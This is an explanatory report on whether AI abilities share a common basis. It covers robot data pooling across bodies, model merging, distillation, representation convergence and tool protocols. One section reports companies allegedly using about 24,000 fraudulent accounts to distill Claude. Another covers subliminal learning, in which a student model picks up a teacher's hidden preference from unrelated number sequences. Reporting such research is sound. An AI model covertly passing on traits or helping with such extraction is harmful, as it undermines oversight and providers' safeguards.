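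Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. One common factor explained 90% of the variance in scores, with a first eigenvalue of 4.50. Larger samples give lower but still high figures. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a common factor explained 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found about half in a much larger and more varied collection of tests.

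Part of the common factor's share is an effect of the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including measurement errors that affect only one benchmark. The models' ages also contribute, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, whatever the cause. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so age accounts for only some of it.

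Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, though the later group contained only four models. When he removed the common factor, the remainders of the scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But subtracting a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the remainders to sum to nearly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The way the remainders grouped is more informative. The harder mathematics and science tests grouped together, as did school arithmetic and coding.

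#### One ability or many?

A strong common factor has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Models also share much of their training text, and developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

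Suppose a small developer spends one unit of effort on each of mathematics, coding and translation, and a large one spends ten on each. The large developer's model will be better at all three, so scores on the three skills will be strongly correlated across the two models, even if work on mathematics did nothing for coding. Such a correlation therefore isn't evidence that learning one skill improves a model's performance on another.

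Epoch AI sees some support for the contingent case in the second component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and this pattern matches Anthropic's known priorities. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, because they would have less reason to buy that data if one ability improved everything.

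Training experiments test the question more directly, because they change a model's training and measure the effect on its abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved some other abilities and worsened others. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

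How much a developer loses by training separate specialists instead of one general model depends on whether abilities share a common basis. If abilities are mostly separate, the developer loses little, because training in one would not have improved the others. If they all depend on one underlying ability, each specialist misses the improvement that training in the others would have brought.

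## Can robots with different bodies learn from each other's data?

Robots allow a more direct test of whether abilities share a common basis than scores across many language models, which can't answer the question. Laboratories record their robots doing tasks, and the robots, cameras and tasks differ from one laboratory to another. Researchers can train one copy of a network on a single laboratory's recordings and another copy on every laboratory's recordings, then run both on the same robot. If the second copy does better, the other robots' data helped.

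A person usually has to guide a robot through each demonstration, so most laboratories have few recordings. Transfer between robots would therefore be useful, because transfer tends to help most when data are scarce. But differences between the robots' bodies could make it harder, since a command that makes one arm lift a cup might make another knock it over.

### How one policy controls many robots

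A policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the spoon", into movements. To train one on recordings from many robots, researchers first need a common format. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) chose one camera view from each data set and described every movement by seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it is open. They put each data set's numbers on a common scale with 256 steps. The policy predicts a step for each number, and each robot's software converts the steps back into its own units.

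Suppose the policy's highest output step stands for the largest sideways movement in a data set. That movement might be 2 cm for a small arm and 6 cm for a large one, so the same output would move the two grippers different distances. The directions could differ too, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't align the robots' coordinate systems. Presumably the policy had to learn from the images what its outputs would do.

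Most recent policies start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web. For example, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that starts from Gemma 3, as TranslateGemma and MedGemma do. A smaller network attached to Gemma refines random noise, in five rounds, into the next 50 movement commands, which is one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer set, and a simple controller drives its joints towards each target position.

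In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a policy trained on an arm with six joints succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on that arm and 62.2% on an arm with seven, averaged over six tasks. Commands to an arm can specify either the angle of each joint or the position of the gripper. Arms with different numbers of joints can share gripper positions, but Ai and colleagues used joint angles in their transfer tests because gripper positions had made no noticeable difference with their earlier models.

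### When pooling helps and when it hurts

O'Neill and colleagues collected over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in 34 laboratories. The collection was still growing when they trained their policies, so they used data from nine kinds of robot arm. These policies are now outdated, but they allow an unusually clear comparison, because RT-1-X has the same 35-million-weight design as an earlier policy, RT-1, and differs only in being trained on the pooled data.

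Five of the tests used robots with little data of their own. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model on four of them, and its average success rate was 50% higher. It had the same advantage over RT-1 trained only on the local data, so the gain came from the other robots' recordings rather than a better network.

Pooling data from different robots made the small network worse on robots that already had plenty of data. The table gives success rates. RT-2-X is a much larger policy, with 55 billion weights, that starts from a vision-language model.

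| Robot and test site | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, local data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google Robot, Google | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that RT-1-X was too small for so much varied data, which fits the idea that tasks compete for capacity. RT-2-X avoided the loss, but this table has no RT-2 trained only on local data. The table therefore shows that a large model can absorb the pooled data, but not how much the data helped.

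A billion weights may no longer be enough for the largest pools of training data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by the company Generalist, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. The 1-billion-weight model soon stopped improving at predicting the next movement in a task left out of training, while the 6- and 7-billion-weight models kept improving. Generalist compares this to the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in much smaller language models.

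Pooling data can also hurt performance when some of the demonstrations are bad. Ai and colleagues ranked recordings of laundry folding by speed and quality, then trained policies on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Adding the worse recordings sometimes lowered performance. But when the researchers labelled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept rising as they added data. At run time, they could ask the policy for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

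Google DeepMind found in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) that the benefit of pooling data from different robots depends on how much data a robot already has. The researchers trained one policy for three robots: ALOHA, which has two arms and a large data set; a pair of Franka arms with a moderate amount of data; and Apollo, a humanoid with little data. They tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had practised. Adding the other robots' data helped Apollo most and ALOHA least.

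They also tried motion transfer, a new architecture and training procedure meant to align the movements of different bodies. It made the pooled data more useful for ALOHA and the Franka arms, but helped the humanoid less. The researchers suggest that the method works less well when the bodies differ more.

### Doing a task that only another robot has practised

Pooling can do more than improve performance on tasks a robot has already practised. O'Neill and colleagues tested the Google Robot on skills that were missing from its own data but present in recordings of the WidowX, a different arm. This time they had a matched comparison for the large policy:

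| Training data for the 55-billion-weight policy | Skills from the WidowX data | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Google Robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| Pooled | 75.8% | 61% |
| Pooled, without the main WidowX data set | 42.8% | 54% |

Removing the WidowX data set erased 33 of the 48.5 points that pooling had added, so about two thirds of the gain depended on that arm's recordings. Pooling had no overall effect on performance with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, probably because the policy could already recognise them from its training on web data.

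Google DeepMind used a similar test for ALOHA. Nearly all of ALOHA's recordings took place on a table top, while the Franka data included hanging tools on an upright panel and taking them down. Policies trained on one robot's data did poorly on tasks from another robot's data. The policy trained on pooled data with motion transfer did much better, completing whole tasks rather than only parts of them.

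Physical Intelligence tested a harder skill, folding shirts. It had recorded folding mostly on a light pair of arms, and never on its two UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. Its policy, π0.7, had been trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms, and it folded shirts on them with an 80% success rate.

For comparison, ten experienced operators who had also never folded a shirt with these arms controlled them remotely. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and scored slightly higher than the policy on a measure that gives credit for partly finished folds (90.9% against 85.6%). The policy's 80% success rate looks impressive next to the human result, but the comparison doesn't show how much the policy lost by learning on another body. Measuring that would require a policy trained on folding data from the UR5e arms.

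π0.7 also didn't simply copy the source robot's movements. With the light arms, operators often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, the policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits them better. It may have learned this grip from the arms' other tasks and combined it with what it knew about folding.

Folding improved further when a separate image model gave the policy pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Almost any robot can use a picture of a half-folded shirt, whereas a list of joint angles is useful only to a robot with similar joints.

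### Learning from people

A person's body differs from a robot arm more than most robot arms differ from one another, but recordings of people are much easier to collect. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks. Software tracked their hands, and the researchers converted the position of the palm and two fingers into an equivalent gripper position. They then fine-tuned π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, on equal shares of human and robot data.

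The human recordings totalled 14 hours, and each set covered something that the robot recordings lacked.

| Task | Only in the human recordings | Score with robot data | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

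On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On the table-clearing task, the robot's own data worked much better. Data from a different robot also helped with clearing the table, but less than the robot's own data did, so human data had much the same effect as data from another robot.

The benefit depended on how varied the policy's pretraining was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. Human recordings didn't help after little or no robot pretraining, but helped substantially at 75% and above. Adding data from other kinds of robot to the pretraining increased the gain further. Policies with less varied pretraining had separate internal representations of human and robot recordings, and these overlapped more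 as pretraining became more varied.

*PhysBrain* (2025) also found human video useful. Training a vision-language model on first-person video before adapting it to robots reduced the robot data it needed and raised its success rate.

In April 2026, Generalist reported good results with no robot data in pretraining at all. It trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while doing ordinary activities, then used about an hour of robot data for each task. It gave comparisons for three tasks:

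| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence that human recordings helped, because they show the same design with and without pretraining. GEN-1 also used more computation, reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model, so its lead over GEN-0 can't all come from extra recordings. Generalist says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

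Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Generalist produced these figures by testing their own policies on tasks they chose. The 2023 project came closer to an outside test. It ran its policies on several laboratories' robots and compared them with models those laboratories had built for their own data, although the laboratories were also partners in the project. The experiment with the six- and seven-joint arms supports the idea of sharing between similar arms, but it tested a different policy, so it doesn't check the companies' figures.

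### Which abilities cross between bodies

Object recognition seems to carry over most easily, and much of it comes from web data rather than from other robots. O'Neill and colleagues trained a policy with 5 billion weights from scratch, without a vision-language model, and it scored 0% on the borrowed skills and 1% on unfamiliar objects and surroundings. With web pretraining, which taught the policy what objects such as spoons look like, the same design scored 44.4% and 52%. The robot data taught the policy how to pick them up.

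Planning also carries over well, because a plan can be written in words. In Google DeepMind's full system, one model divides "pack the suitcase for a trip to London" into steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and another turns each step into movement. The first model's steps don't depend on how many joints the robot has. Egg sorting is similar. The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and the human recordings added the rule about colour.

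Movement carries over too, at least between similar grippers. Kareer and colleagues used human data to train the planning part of their policy, the movement part, or both, and the policy worked best when they used it for both parts. With human data for planning alone, a robot told to pick up a spice bottle sometimes took one that was already on the tray. With human data for movement alone, the planner kept repeating "pick up spice bottle" after the robot had picked it up.

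The evidence is much weaker for fine contact and new kinds of hand. Every robot in the π0.7 tests had grippers with two parallel jaws. Kareer and colleagues couldn't easily tell from video how far a person's hand was open, so their policy learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. Google DeepMind did transfer skills from ALOHA to the humanoid, which has fingers, so some grasping can transfer to a different hand. But RT-X received only images and instructions, and π0.7 added only the robot's joint positions, so neither could learn from touch how hard to press. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a September 2026 survey, current methods still struggle when a robot differs greatly from those in the training data.

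Even between familiar bodies, a transferred skill is less reliable than a practised one. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, compared with 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It could do some short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones, from a single instruction, but it needed step-by-step instructions from a person to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After the researchers trained a planner on those instructions, the robot did the task alone about as well, with no new demonstrations of the movements. The researchers say they can't be sure which tasks were new, because their data set is so large that it may contain related actions.

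### Do the gains grow with the number of robots?

Two results suggest that adding more kinds of robot to the training data keeps helping. RT-2-X did worse on skills from other robots' data when it was trained without the main WidowX data set, and π0.5 gained more from human recordings after pretraining on additional kinds of robot. But adding robots also adds recordings, tasks and scenes, so neither experiment measures the effect of the number of bodies alone.

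Ai and colleagues tested the effect of task variety separately from the amount of data, but did not do the same for the variety of robot bodies. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version was much worse at new short tasks. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of its recordings mattered more than their volume.

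Simulation makes it easy to create more bodies. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one walking policy on about 1,000 simulated humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. It then controlled real robots, including some with altered joint limits, without further training. But walking doesn't require handling objects, and researchers can't generate thousands of real arms. To find out whether a tenth kind of arm adds as much as a second, they would need to spread the same number of recordings and the same mix of tasks over more kinds of arm.

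## Can what one model has learned be moved into another?

Developers can pool robot recordings only if somebody still has them and can share them. Often the data are private or lost, and only the trained models are available. There are several ways to transfer what such a model has learned, and they differ greatly in how similar the two models must be. Adding weights together works only between models of the same design, usually with the same base model. Training one model on another's answers works between almost any two models that handle the same kind of data.

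### Adding and subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which records what fine-tuning changed:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

To merge several fine-tuned models, a developer adds their task vectors to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

The scaling factor λ sets how strongly the changes apply. Developers can choose it by trying several values on examples kept out of training.

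Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1, 1). Fine-tuning on task A changes them to (1.4, 1), and fine-tuning on task B changes them to (1, 0.7). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.3). With λ = 1, the merged model is (1.4, 0.7), which keeps both changes.

Suppose fine-tuning on task C gives weights of (0.6, 1.2), and so a task vector of (−0.4, 0.2). Merging A with C gives (1, 1.2). The changes to the first weight cancel, so everything the model learned from task A is lost.

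Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually nearly at right angles to each other, as A's and B's are. They suggest this is why adding them causes so little interference. Subtraction also works. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

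The models need a common base because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. For example, a tiny network can remove the minus sign from a number using two units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result only if it is positive, and the network adds the two results. With weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. With weights (−1, 1), the roles are swapped, but the network gives the same answers. Averaging the two networks gives weights of (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

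Fine-tuned copies of one base model avoid most of this trouble because their units start in the same places. Reviewing earlier work, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) note in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* that networks that share part of their training can often be averaged without losing accuracy, but averaging networks trained completely separately can be catastrophic. Some methods reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging. Most merging research avoids the problem by using a single base model.

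### How many models fit into one?

The table gives older results, from before 2025. Each percentage is the merged model's performance on the specialists' tasks, relative to the specialists' own performance.

| Models | Two merged | Eight merged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP image classifiers (Ilharco and colleagues) | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| PaLM-2, 8 billion weights (Yadav and colleagues) | 66% | 39% |
| PaLM-2 after instruction tuning, 8 billion weights (Yadav and colleagues) | 91% | 86% |

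Yadav and colleagues think instruction tuning made the models easier to merge by separating the weights that different tasks use. The instruction-tuned base model was already better at unfamiliar tasks, so a merged model that lost most of what the specialists had learned would still have scored fairly well.

They also tested the merged models on kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. When they merged more than six large instruction-tuned specialists, the merged model did better on these tasks than a single model trained jointly on all eight kinds of training task. This is some evidence that merging can produce broader ability, although the new tasks were ordinary language exercises.

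Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit changes as the number of specialists grows. They made 10,866 merged models from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. On average, the loss followed

loss = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

- k is the number of specialists.
- The floor is the loss that the merged model would approach with unlimited specialists.
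- A sets how much can be gained by adding specialists, and b is a small constant.

The floor and A both depend on the size of the model. If b is zero, going from one specialist to two removes half of A, while going from eight to nine removes only 1/72 of it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which cancels out the specialists' individual quirks and leaves less for each extra specialist to cancel. In their experiments, six of the nine specialists gave about 90% of the total improvement. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, at around three specialists.

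According to Wang and colleagues, merging approaches the performance of joint training with almost no computation, though someone has to train the specialists first. Their test also favoured merging, because the specialists covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and coding, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the solutions in their mathematics and science data. In a later test with 16 specialists in more varied fields, including Japanese and medicine, the loss still followed the same law.

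Public models that different people have fine-tuned for their own purposes are a harder test of merging. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 such models for each of four base models and merged random subsets of them. Of the six merging methods they tried, only simple task arithmetic reliably improved on both the base model and the individual fine-tuned models. The improvement was generally less than 1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks.

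Merging can also fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried 22 merges, and seven fell well below the base model. One combined two public specialist models with 7 billion weights each, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. PRISM, in the last row, is the paper's proposed repair method.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
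|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coding specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain merge | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Merge with PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Both specialists were good at school arithmetic, but the plain merge was not. Cancellation alone can't explain this, because it only returns weights to their base values. The absolute size of the specialists' disagreements was a better warning sign than how often their weights had moved in opposite directions, which didn't predict which merges would collapse. Lee and colleagues used this size to compute a score that flagged five of the seven failed merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They then used the score to predict 14 more merges in advance and got 12 right.

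PRISM averages the task vectors, discards the smaller changes and shrinks the rest. It discards more where the specialists disagree more. In five of the failed merges, it brought the merged model back to about the base model's level. This prevents the damage but seems to lose much of what the specialists had learned, since the repaired model in the table scored far below the mathematics specialist on harder mathematics.

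Training a specialist for longer can improve it but make it worse for merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image specialists averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but that merging the less-trained versions gave about 3% higher accuracy with three common methods. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect depends on the merging method. Simple averaging got much worse when the specialists had overfitted their training data, while methods that discard part of each task vector worked best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point.

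Better methods can raise the number of models worth merging. Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, found that as they merged more specialist models, the combined changes spanned fewer independent directions. Counteracting this improved merges of up to 20 image specialists by more than 10%. But a specialist trained without merging in mind may still be a poor component for a merge, which makes it harder for gains to accumulate across developers who don't coordinate.

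### Keeping the specialists' weights separate

Developers can avoid cancellation by leaving the base model unchanged and storing each specialist's changes in an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, represents the changes to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights, while two 4,096 by 16 grids have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many.

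A developer can load a different adapter for each task, which keeps the adapters from interfering with each other but allows only one to be used at a time. Combining adapters can make them interfere again. LoraHub, one of the methods that Hitit and colleagues review, takes a weighted average of adapters, with the weights tuned on a set of test examples. An adapter is also useless without the base model it was trained on.

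A mixture of experts is a model that contains several specialists, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them to process each token. Developers normally train the experts together on pooled data, but *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a way to train them separately, so that a hospital or publisher could contribute an expert without handing over its data.

The FlexOlmo team first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Each data owner would then take a copy and train it on 50 billion tokens of their own. The team combined eight experts, one for public data and seven for data sets treated as private for the experiment. The assembled model had 37 billion weights and used four experts, or 20 billion weights, at a time. Training the router on another 5 billion tokens was optional.

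Eight complete models would have 56 billion weights, so the experts share part of the network. Each expert keeps its own weights, which avoids the cancellation in merging, but the model gets larger with every contributor. It also uses nearly three times as many weights as the public model to process each token. Every owner has to start from the same public model, so this method can't combine a Qwen specialist with a Gemma one.

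### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can cross that boundary. The student needs only the teacher's answers, so the two models can have different designs, sizes and developers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a student could gain this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model, R1, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then used R1 to produce training examples for smaller models from other companies. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had 1.5 to 32 billion weights and learned from about 800,000 examples. Another student was based on Meta's Llama.

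DeepSeek compared its 32-billion-weight Qwen student with a model of the same size that it trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the student and 58.45 for the other model. The French company Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-weight model and found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91. The advantage of distillation therefore varies a lot. Neither comparison counts the resources used to train the teacher, which is fair only if the teacher already exists.

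DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that surpassing the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A student model can also lose abilities that the teacher's examples don't use. This happened to Gemma when Cheng and colleagues trained it on a larger Qwen model's solutions to math problems.

#### Distillation without permission

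Customers who buy access to a model can copy some of what it has learned. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude, in breach of its terms of service (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

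According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skills at coding, using tools and reasoning as an agent. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

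OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a US congressional committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article notes that American developers are also accused of using other people's work without permission.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5's release that August. The list may mix R1's original training with that of later versions.

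China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data, which would mean that learned knowledge is moving in both directions.

These accusations come from the accused companies' competitors and a rival government, and none includes a measurement of how much the accused companies' models improved. The number of exchanges shows only how much material a company collected. DeepSeek's own student models learned a great deal from about 800,000 examples, so several million exchanges could plausibly make a difference. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

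#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes learn things that its training data don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one version of the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

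The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student have the same base model. A small example shows why a shared base could matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results, and the first weight stores a liking for cats. The base model has weights (1, 1) and the teacher has (1.4, 1). On the input (1, 1), which is unrelated to cats, the base model outputs 2 and the teacher outputs 2.4. A student that starts from the base and learns to output 2.4 by gradient descent will raise both weights equally, to (1.2, 1.2), and so pick up half of the teacher's liking for cats. A student with a different base, say (2, 0.4), already outputs 2.4 and learns nothing from this input.

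Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class, and small Qwen and Gemma models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, so it may not be a general property of distillation. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, which makes the GPT results hard to check. The traits in these experiments are preferences rather than skills, so subliminal learning isn't yet a way to give a model a useful ability, though it is a reason to worry about what else a student picks up from its teacher.

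### Do separately trained models form similar concepts?

Distillation transfers knowledge through a model's outputs. A more direct transfer might be possible if separately trained models had similar internal representations of the world. Models convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tend to give similar inputs similar embeddings. The numbers differ from model to model, so researchers instead compare which inputs have similar embeddings in each model.

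A common test compares two models' nearest neighbours for the same input. If one model's three closest words to "cat" are "kitten", "dog" and "tiger", and the other's are "kitten", "tiger" and "sofa", the lists overlap on two out of three. Averaging this overlap across many inputs gives a score for the pair.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one learned from images and the other from text. The paper suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical description of reality, because the same world produced all their training data.

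#### Translating between models

If two models arrange their concepts in the same pattern, it should be possible to match the patterns without paired examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) did this with vec2vec, a method for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. Vec2vec learned to map both models' embeddings into a shared space and back out, without data showing which embeddings from the two models came from the same text.

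In one test, researchers translated embeddings from the Granite model into those of the GTR model. For 99% of texts, the translated embedding was closer to GTR's own embedding of that text than to GTR's embedding of any other text. Without translation, the right match ranked around 4,169th on average. An older method for aligning two sets of points improved the average rank only to about 2,774th.

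This is strong evidence that the models had similar structure. But vec2vec translates the embedding a model has already produced for a text. It doesn't transfer the model's ability to process new texts, which is in its weights.

#### How much really converges?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the evidence for convergence. Models can score higher on some similarity measures by chance when they are larger or have more layers to compare. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the data to destroy any real correspondence between the two models, then measured how much similarity remained. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction removed most of the upward trend in measures of overall structure, but the trend in nearest neighbours survived. The models became more alike in which items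 they placed close together, such as "kitten" and "cat", but not in how close they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, accept that neighbour overlap is a weak form of agreement, but show that the correction could itself have erased the trend in overall structure because of how it treats the best match among many pairs of layers. They conclude that the question remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that matching patterns could be accidental correlations, and argues that a better test would look at what each model uses its representations for.

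In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer, and see whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two models' internal representations are interchangeable.

#### Does each system think in its own language?

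Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that each system thinks in its own language is true of models' raw weights and embeddings. Averaging the weights of two networks that do exactly the same job can produce a network that outputs nonsense, and one model can't use another's embeddings until they are translated.

He seems to have been too pessimistic in thinking that translation would have to start from shared examples. Translating between Granite and GTR required none, because the two models' concepts could be matched by their similar arrangement alone. This has so far worked best for text embeddings, and translating a skill, such as MedGemma's ability to describe a tissue slide, would be a much bigger step.

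Language models also share a common language, human text, which neither side of the 2008 debate made much of. Because they have all learned to read and write it, a Qwen model can learn from R1's written reasoning without access to R1's internal concepts. The Qwen model still has to be trained on that reasoning, and each different base model has to be trained separately.

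## How much do shared tools and written skill files add?

Developers can give models a tool to use or a file of instructions to read instead of training each base model separately. The same tool or file can work with models from different companies.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model uses a tool by writing a request that other software carries out:

1. The harness adds a description of each tool to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. The description covers what the tool does and what information it needs.
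2. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and that information.
3. The harness runs the tool, or sends the request to a program that does.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to answer or to make another request.

*Toolformer* (2023), by Timo Schick and colleagues, showed early on that language models could teach themselves to use tools. The paper is now of historical interest, because coding agents call tools at almost every step.

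### One protocol for many models

Developers used to write separate code to connect each application to each tool. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connections. If they all support one protocol, developers need to write only 110 connectors, one for each application and one for each tool. In 1991, the Knowledge Sharing Effort hoped for the same kind of saving from its intermediate language.

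Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a standard. An application such as the code editor VS Code contains an MCP client, which sends the model's requests to a server, a program that offers one or more tools. In an example from the MCP project's July 2026 release post, a request to a search tool contains the tool's name ("search"), the query ("otters") and some details about the application. The request doesn't depend on the model's weights or design, so any model that can write such a request can use the tool.

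MCP standardises the format of requests but not their meaning. A tool's developer describes in ordinary language what the tool does, and the model reads the description. This avoids the 1991 project's problem of agreeing on a shared vocabulary.

Since the July release, each request includes everything the server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. A tool that needs to keep information between calls gives the model a label to send back with the next call. The project's maintainers found this worked better than hiding the information from the model, because the model can pass the label from one tool to another.

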